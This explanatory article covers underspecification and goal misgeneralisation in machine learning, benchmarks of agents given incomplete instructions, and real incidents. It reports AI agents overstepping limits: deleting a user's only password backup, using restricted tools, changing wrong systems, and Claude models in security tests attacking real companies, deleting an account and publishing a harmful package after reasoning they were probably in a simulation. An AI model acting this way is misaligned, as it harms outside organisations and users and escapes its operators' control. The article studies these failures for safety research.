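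A million more of the old records would not have helped, because the two rules agree on all of them. If 20 of the 1,000 training requests had carried a code without an airline cancellation, Rule A would have scored 100 per cent and Rule B 98, and that difference could have led training to favour Rule A. But someone would first have had to realise that one could occur without the other.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. To test a training procedure for underspecification, they repeated it and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the arbitrary choices made during training.

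They trained 50 copies of one image classifier in this way. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The wider spread shows that the copies had learned different things, and their scores on the standard test did little to predict which would do best on the pixelated images. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease likewise varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in their training than on the standard test.

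Underspecification can also occur in models that are not neural networks, such as those used to forecast epidemics. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so early case counts fit both pairs of values equally well. Yet in the standard model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5 per cent with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program started. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as how long real patients stay infectious.

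Some bad shortcuts arise differently. D'Amour and colleagues mention a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement that the rest of the image may have lacked, so the predictor with the best score on those data had to use it. Every copy trained on them would tend to rely on the ink too. In the airline's case, by contrast, the model could have learned a rule that works everywhere without any loss of accuracy, but the data gave no basis for choosing that rule.

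Later findings suggest that increasing a model's size reduces some of this arbitrariness. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their random seeds. After diverging early in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smaller models' never did. Agreement was less reliable on infrequent words.

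However, the copies may agree and still be wrong, since all of them may have learned Rule B. Something similar happens when one model answers repeatedly. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that when coding models wrote ten programs for an incomplete task, all ten often behaved identically. This happened on between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of such tasks in one benchmark, and in those cases comparing the programs did not show that anything was missing from the task.

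Developers also cannot always rely on the model with the best test score. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when few training labels were wrong, models that were more accurate in training conditions were also more accurate in new ones. When many labels were wrong and training continued until the models fitted them all, models that did better in training conditions did worse in new ones. Stopping training early avoided this reversal in a test on satellite images.

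### A goal that matched only in training

A system that has learned the wrong rule can appear to pursue the wrong goal when it acts over many steps. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than the intended goal. It is a form of underspecification, and it can happen even if the reward is exactly right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

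Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. That is the same share as the 20 unusual refund requests, and the fix has the same limitation, because the researchers knew that they had to vary the coin's position. The game already generated a new level with different obstacles each time, but this variety had not been enough.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this kind of failure from incompetence. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. It could observe the penalties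 but kept following, even though standing still would have scored better.

A language model did something similar without further training. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asked for both values before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" The instructions had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values, but the examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

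Such a system may not have a goal. Shah and colleagues do not claim that it has a desire or any internal representation of a goal. Under their definition, the system must be able to do the intended task in the new setting but behave there in a way that fits some other task. Several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. The agent in the coin game might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "go right" over that description.

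A system can also create the new conditions itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. The agent was learning throughout the experiment, so there was no separate release.

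*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the underlying problem as a theorem. If the training situations do not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in other situations. The theorem establishes only that this is possible, so experiments have to establish how often it happens and which goal the agent learns.

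Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how 108 agents generalised the goals they had learned. They trained some agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, and others to reach one shape in a first stage of training and another in a second. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations. In 89.7 per cent of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward.

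These agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So there seems to be no general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young could nevertheless predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history, using a model with only a few variables. This is encouraging, but their mazes contained a small, known set of shapes and colours, and a developer of a general-purpose assistant has no such list.

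Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which the effect is extreme. They first trained it to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused the same questions labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero.

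The model had not forgotten the answers. Barzdukas and colleagues describe it as a weighted mixture of ways of behaving:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x)

The left side is the probability of answer y to question x, π₁ and π₂ are Alice's and Bob's behaviour, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Reward on questions labelled A pushed Alice's weight towards 1 and Bob's towards 0, so the model also adopted Alice's refusals. Barzdukas and colleagues put the two characters in the model on purpose and say that natural failures may look quite different. Their experiment shows that a model can improve in training while failing completely elsewhere, without losing any skill. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary models.

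### An instruction that passes through two models

Many robots now use a language model to interpret a request and a smaller model to carry it out. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, note that "clean the kitchen" includes the unspoken expectation that the robot will not mix bleach and ammonia. A robot's plan can violate an expectation like this. The robot can also carry out a sound plan badly, such as by picking up a bag of chips so forcefully that it crushes them. Or its actions may contradict its stated plan, which makes the failure harder to foresee and trace.

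Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, looked for such failures in four commercial robots. They ran 133,400 trials in 44 settings and compared what the user meant, what the language model took the user to mean, and what the smaller action model took the language model to mean. They sorted the failures by where the meaning changed:

| Where the meaning changed | Cases |
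|---|---|
| The language model understood the user, but the action model gave its output another meaning | 78 |
| The language model mistook a remark for a request to act | 70 |
| The language model understood the words but added a goal that the user had never expressed | 1,240 |

In about 94 per cent of the cases, the two models' outputs largely matched each other but not what the user meant. For example, someone makes a remark about music and the robot starts to dance. A check that the robot's movements match the language model's plan would miss these failures, because the plan is already wrong.

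Huang and colleagues used a search designed to find failures, so the counts do not measure how often a robot misbehaves in ordinary use. The counts also varied greatly with the robot's configuration. With the same 19 available actions, one robot produced no failures under one personality setting and 140 under another.

### People misunderstand one another too

People's concepts also differ. The word "apple" makes one person think of a sweet red one and another of a tart green one, but they can still shop together. People can also cooperate when they define "love" or "democracy" differently. So it would be unreasonable to demand that a machine's concepts match ours exactly. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) say in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that for effective teamwork it is enough if the machine's results fit human concepts, whatever process produced them.

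A learned rule can fit every familiar case and fail on the next one, as Rule B did. Ilievski and colleagues think that people generalise well from a few examples because they share a lot of background knowledge about how objects and other people behave, and because they look for causes. Statistical learning relies mainly on correlations. A new employee at the airline might also have used the code as a shortcut, but she would know that codes do not entitle anyone to money, and would probably wonder why a passenger who had changed his mind was asking for a refund.

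Rane and colleagues, in their paper on concept alignment, describe how people in conversation also adapt to each other's words and behaviour, and cite evidence that this is crucial for clearing up misunderstandings while solving a problem together. Shared experience helps because both speakers can refer to the same things. People also consider what the other person may not know, as most participants in the maze experiment did. When existing words are too clumsy, people invent new ones, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin" through playing and discussing games.

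Machines can do much of this. A user can correct an AI assistant, and the assistant can ask what the user meant. But a misunderstanding can't be repaired until somebody notices it. The mistake is obvious as soon as the robot starts to dance, but the refund model's mistakes are harder to notice because a passenger who receives money she was not owed is unlikely to report it.

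## What do AI agents do when their instructions leave something out?

Almost every request to an AI agent leaves something out, and the agent then has to guess, ask or stop. Researchers test which it does by taking a task with a known correct outcome, removing part of the instructions and running the agent again. They score it against the complete version to measure the effect of the omission. Like the SAIL-ON novelty tests, this method covers only cases that someone has already thought of.

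### Requirements missing from a prompt

Developers who build a product on a language model write a *prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI travel adviser. Its prompt specifies a friendly tone and rules out bookings but does not mention visas, so a user could follow the advice and be refused entry at the border.

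The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of computer code. Some came from real prompts. A language model proposed the others, and human annotators picked out the important ones. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task and omitted the rest, and the selection rotated so that every requirement was sometimes stated and sometimes omitted. A script or another language model then checked whether each output met each requirement. On a sample, these checks agreed with a person's judgement 95.6 per cent of the time.

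When a prompt omitted a requirement, the share of outputs from Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini that met it fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. Yet in 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7 per cent. It was 22.9 per cent for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. One of these was to warn travellers about weather that could affect their plans.

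Real prompts did little to make up for this weakness. Only 14.3 per cent of the requirements taken from them were conditional, and the models usually met the others even when they were not stated. So the models supplied what nearly every user wants but often missed requirements that matter only in special cases, which keep arising in open-ended settings.

A model that meets a requirement by default can also stop meeting it after an update. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to make product descriptions easy to skim. A shop that relied on this default would have had nothing in its prompt to remind anyone to check for it.

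Yang and colleagues recommend tracking all the important requirements, stated or not, and retesting them after every update. First, though, the developer has to discover them. If developers do this by reading outputs and looking for mistakes, the number they must read to find one missing requirement is

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r · v · n)

Here p is the desired chance of finding the requirement, r is the share of inputs to which it applies, v is how often the model violates it on those inputs, and n is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If the requirement applies to a fifth of inputs, the model violates it on half of those, and the developer notices every violation, the developer needs 29 outputs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the developer notices only half the violations, the number rises to 59.

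Stating every requirement did not solve the problem either. The models met 98.7 per cent of requirements stated one at a time. When a single prompt stated 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent. Some requirements conflicted. Asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow, for example, made the models less likely to describe how the code handled errors. The models also neglected other requirements for no obvious reason. A program that chose which requirements to state, and could leave out those the model already met, improved Llama's results and shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent.

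These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns on two more tasks and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also old now. The finding about updates may hold for longer, because an updated model has no instruction to keep meeting a requirement that the developer never stated.

### Missing goals, context and limits

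An agent that acts on files and accounts can do more damage than one that writes a bad product description. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and prepared seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing.

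For instance, the complete version of one task asked for the number of lines in a file, while the version without a goal named the file but not what to do with it. The version of a sales-report task without context left out which data source was authoritative. Versions without constraints left out limits on what the agent was allowed to do or look at.

Each of five models ran in all four *harnesses*, the programs that run a model as an agent, with three repeats, for a total of 20,160 runs. *Completion* meant the agent produced the required result through the required steps. *Compliance* meant it broke none of the constraints in the complete version, including any that its own instructions omitted. *Success* required both.

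| What was wrong with the instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

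Without a clear goal, the agents mostly failed to finish. Without clear context, they also often failed, and they used about 60 per cent more text than with complete instructions, probably because they were searching through possible sources. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as with complete instructions but broke the rules in nearly every run, which checking only for completion would not have revealed.

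### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

The 4.7 per cent figure is easy to misread. The tasks included *restricted tools*, which gave access to protected information or did things outside the task's limits. In a meeting-scheduling task, one tool opened a "readiness profile" and another fetched a "validation packet". The complete instructions prohibited using either tool, and each tool's description included a warning that it exposed private data and was not needed.

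The version without constraints left out the prohibition and the warnings, and the agent's instructions were to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Fetching the packet still counted as a violation, though a conscientious new employee with the same instructions might well have fetched it too.

This makes it a very demanding test of whether an agent can infer a limit. The task's owners would presumably have objected if asked beforehand about reading protected credentials, so by that standard the behaviour was misaligned. The agent had little reason to expect the objection, but it did not need to guess the exact rule, because it could have finished the task without opening either item. The result therefore shows that the agents had kept to the limits because of explicit warnings, not because they avoided whatever their task did not need.

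The ambiguous version was somewhat fairer because it gave the agents a rule to apply. It still told them not to retrieve material that was clearly secret, but it described both tools as useful for the final submission, which hid the fact that the rule applied to these tools. Compliance was 46.6 per cent.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, used a milder test, in which the agent could often work out the limit by looking around. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains two junk files, two project files and the only backup of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but in one run Claude Code deleted everything.

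They gave Claude Code pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included a statement of what the user had authorised. The agent exceeded its authority in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1 per cent of those without it. The 17.1 per cent rate is much lower than the failure rate in AM-Bench, but the result supports the same conclusion about explicit limits. Qu and colleagues warn that a benchmark that spells out the limits may test only whether an agent can match its actions to the text, not whether it can judge where the limits are.

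The harness mattered more than the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent, while three more permissive harnesses had rates of 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the harness. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that generates scenarios designed to bring out this behaviour, found it in about one in five harmless tasks.

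### Changing the wrong thing

Even an agent that respects every limit it knows about may act on the wrong object. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Each family is based on a documented incident, a publicly catalogued security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. The data-destruction tasks, for example, draw on GitLab's deletion of its own production database in 2017.

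Each family has 32 versions of the same instruction, for a total of 2,208. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its object, and whether a mistake would be contained or would affect a shared or live system. The correct action and the simulated environment stay the same, so differences in behaviour can be attributed to the wording. The agents could run commands without asking permission for each one. A program then compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had done what was intended, changed a wrong object or gone further than necessary.

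Across five combinations of model and harness, the agents acted on a wrong object in 13.1 to 31.8 per cent of runs and exceeded the necessary scope in 24.9 to 44.4 per cent. Many runs had both faults, and 27.0 to 46.3 per cent had at least one. Of the runs in which the agent took action, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent had at least one fault.

The next table shows what happened in those runs as the wording went from clearest to vaguest, or from low stakes to high.

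| What changed in the instruction | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong object | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object became unclear | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| The action became unclear | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| The stakes became higher | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Instructions led to by far the most harm when they left unclear which object was meant. Told to remove "the old one" when several things fitted that description, an agent would often remove a plausible candidate. Vagueness about the action was easier to recover from if only one object could be meant. The agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0 per cent of runs where a mistake could affect a shared or live system, compared with 65.5 per cent where it would be contained. Most people would want to check first before acting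 on a shared or live system.

How often agents exceeded the necessary scope also varied with the kind of system. They did so in 77.2 per cent of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks and 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic tasks. The rate was no higher than 37.6 per cent for any other kind of task. Many settings that control traffic or alerts are shared, so a change meant for one service can affect others.

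These rates do not predict how often agents cause accidents at work. The benchmark accepts one correct action per task, so it could mark a defensible alternative wrong. A human operator would also know more about the organisation than the agent does, and many companies require approval for risky changes. Ji and colleagues describe their results as a stress test of agents that act without such approval.

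AM-Bench's results seem more reassuring than UnderSpecBench's, since its agents still complied more than 91 per cent of the time when context was missing. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. In AM-Bench, an agent could consult an irrelevant source and fail to finish without breaking any constraint. In UnderSpecBench, an agent that guessed the wrong object had usually changed or deleted something it should have left alone.

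### Why agents seldom ask

In many of these cases, one question to the user would have been enough. The agents in AM-Bench asked for clarification in 31.8 per cent of runs with a missing goal, 15.6 per cent of those with missing context and 4.9 per cent of those with missing constraints. A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal because the request can still look complete.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what answers might have achieved, by giving each run that contained a question the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version:

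estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate on the complete version. With a missing goal, average success rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. With missing constraints, it rises from zero to only 3.2 per cent, because 4.9 per cent of runs contained a question and those would have succeeded 64.8 per cent of the time (0.049 × 0.648 ≈ 0.032). Compliance rises from 4.7 to 9.4 per cent.

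The estimate generously assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent has done no harm before asking, but it covers only the questions the agents did ask. On the same assumptions, an agent that always asked about its limits would succeed 76.5 per cent of the time, as often as one with complete instructions. The small gain therefore reflects how rarely the agents asked and does not show that answers would be useless. Other benchmarks, such as LHAW, test this more directly by letting agents ask a user questions.

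Ji and colleagues also found that agents asked for clarification more often as it became less clear which object the user meant, but not consistently more often when the action was vague or the stakes were high. They suggest that an unclear object gives the agent an easy question to ask, such as which of three branches the user meant. A warning that a system is important does not identify a specific missing fact to ask about.

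Sometimes agents continue even when the gap is obvious. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the description of a task with "xxxx" but kept the agent's record of earlier steps. Some agents carried on, and some of those first noted that the description was missing. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that models were almost unable to detect missing information in one set of medical questions and one set of programming tasks. Rewriting the prompt barely helped, because the missing facts had to come from the user.

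A wrong guess can also persist after the user supplies the missing facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models problems one piece at a time over several messages. The models often assumed details they had not yet received, proposed an answer too early and then relied on it too heavily. They performed 39 per cent worse on average than when they received the whole problem at once. All of these models are now old, but the result shows why it can matter that an agent asks questions before its first attempt.

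Developers can get an agent to ask more questions without changing the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness, but in only 10.5 per cent in the OpenCode harness, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option. More questions are not always better, though, because each one interrupts the user.

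### Do stronger models fill the gaps better?

A stronger model should have an advantage when its surroundings contain clues to what the user left out. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks of this kind. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one each, to listen to a podcast. The agent has to connect the earphones, and should also notice that each person will hear only one stereo channel and that the sound is louder in the right ear. It can fix both problems by changing two settings.

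The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of tasks, and the weakest, the small Gemma 3n, did so in 4.9 per cent. GPT-5 scored 44.9 per cent, higher than the newer GPT-5.1 (20.5) and GPT-5.2 (33.7). Extra time to think helped little or not at all. The scores are low partly because the researchers discarded tasks that every leading model passed. That is a reason for caution about the absolute scores, but it does not explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5.

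Unstated requirements also seem to make a task harder, regardless of how many requirements it has in total. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven models on shopping tasks. Their average accuracy was 51.8 per cent when a request had at most one implied requirement, and 27.2 per cent when it had three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not have this effect.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini reliably met 44.7 per cent of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. But on AM-Bench, two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, had the highest success rates with complete instructions and came fourth and last of the five models when something was unclear or missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse than V4 Flash, though largely because it ran out of time more often.

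UnderSpecBench shows a different problem with rankings. A leaderboard that counted only correct actions would put DeepSeek V4 first, because it took exactly the right action in 36.8 per cent of runs, more than any other system. But it also acted on a wrong object more often than any other system, in 31.8 per cent of runs. It acted in 83.0 per cent of runs and almost never asked a question.

Even AM-Bench did not test the newest models. Huang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to polish their paper, but the newest OpenAI model in their experiment was GPT-5.6. Later models may well do better, and establishing a long-run trend would require comparing more generations of models than these experiments include.

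Greater ability can help only when an agent can infer what its instructions left out. A more capable agent may realise that two people sharing earphones both want to hear the whole podcast. It cannot infer which of two equally old branches a user means, or what a company prohibits if it has no access to the rule. In those cases it has to ask or leave things as they are.

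## What happened when real systems met situations nobody had planned for?

In benchmarks, researchers leave things out of the instructions on purpose and know the right answer. But Anthropic and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, have had to explain failures that began with something they had overlooked. Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' computers during security tests. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, and they blocked junctions during a power cut.

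### Security tests with an open connection

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises whose prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, both believed this.

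A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the secret. These were tests, and the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models.

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

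The review missed a fourth incident, from January. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged in a first pass. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

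Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its intended target, so it looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company. It found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account, although it described the users as real in its written reasoning.

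Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later, and the model went on to reach a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that its surroundings smelled "like the REAL internet" and that publishing to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, but it then decided it was probably in a simulation and continued.

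An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It recognised that it could no longer do the task and tried to end it, but another configuration mistake had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to end the task seven more times. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

The target of the remaining model, which Anthropic used only for research, had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet around it was real, concluded that this internet was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack on its own.

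Anthropic wanted its models to search within the exercise and leave everyone else's systems alone. Nobody had written down the second requirement, presumably because it seemed unnecessary in an environment with no way out.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that anything was wrong. The company also noted that the most recent of the three models had stopped when it found that its target was real. It thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but said it would need more tests to be confident.

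By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had diagnosed an operational failure and two alignment problems. The September assessment went further and called the models' actions misaligned. It named the two problems *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and *recklessness* (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also said that its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because it had based them only on what Claude said it believed.

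One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. The researchers took the results the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent. The research model showed a smaller difference, with 66 per cent for the fresh copies and 31 per cent for the original while it was considering the question.

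The researchers also restarted the models from chosen points in the records after changing some of the evidence. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real internet led it to write that its target might be real about 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 per cent of reruns.

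This is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. If a false belief had been the whole explanation, weakening the belief should have changed what the model did.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unmodified reruns, and a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed that rate. When the researchers added a notice to the site saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23 per cent, and nearly all the remaining cases involved only reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model seems to have accepted that the company was real but assumed that access was permitted.

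The reruns also made the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Anthropic does not know how to extend this figure to a longer run. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions, but if its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely.

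In another set of reruns, the instructions included a way for the research model to end a broken task without penalty. The model always ended the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This supports part of the July diagnosis, because a working way to end the task would probably have prevented that incident.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 had information that it left out of its written reasoning. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested they were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how far to trust the model's own account.

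Anthropic did not find a single cause in training either. One possibility is that the model learned to assume it was in a simulation, since many training tasks take place in one and the assumption would usually be right. The airline's cancellation code was similarly a reliable guide to refunds until the booking system changed. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by claiming, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. However, this became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it.

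Anthropic probably made things worse by leaving out training tasks in which the model could not succeed legitimately and earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and chose the second partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

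In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 still took at least one severely harmful action in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

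Anthropic paused its security tests and resumed them with several changes. Testers must now check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, and a monitor can stop a run in progress. Prompts must state which systems are in scope and express limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". A description is an environment assumption, so it is no use if the connection turns out to be open, whereas an instruction still applies.

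### Two rules about school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars were supposed to do this, but they also had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how these features conflicted with the requirement to stop. Waymo filed the report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

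The features for priority vehicles had not caused this problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The design relied on the car correctly detecting when it was blocking someone, and the new predictions caused errors in that detection.

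Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. Its cars were covering about two million miles a week, so even a rare combination of circumstances would soon occur. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it judged, partly because of this mileage, that similar incidents had probably happened already.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over making way. It reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

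The update did not end the incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

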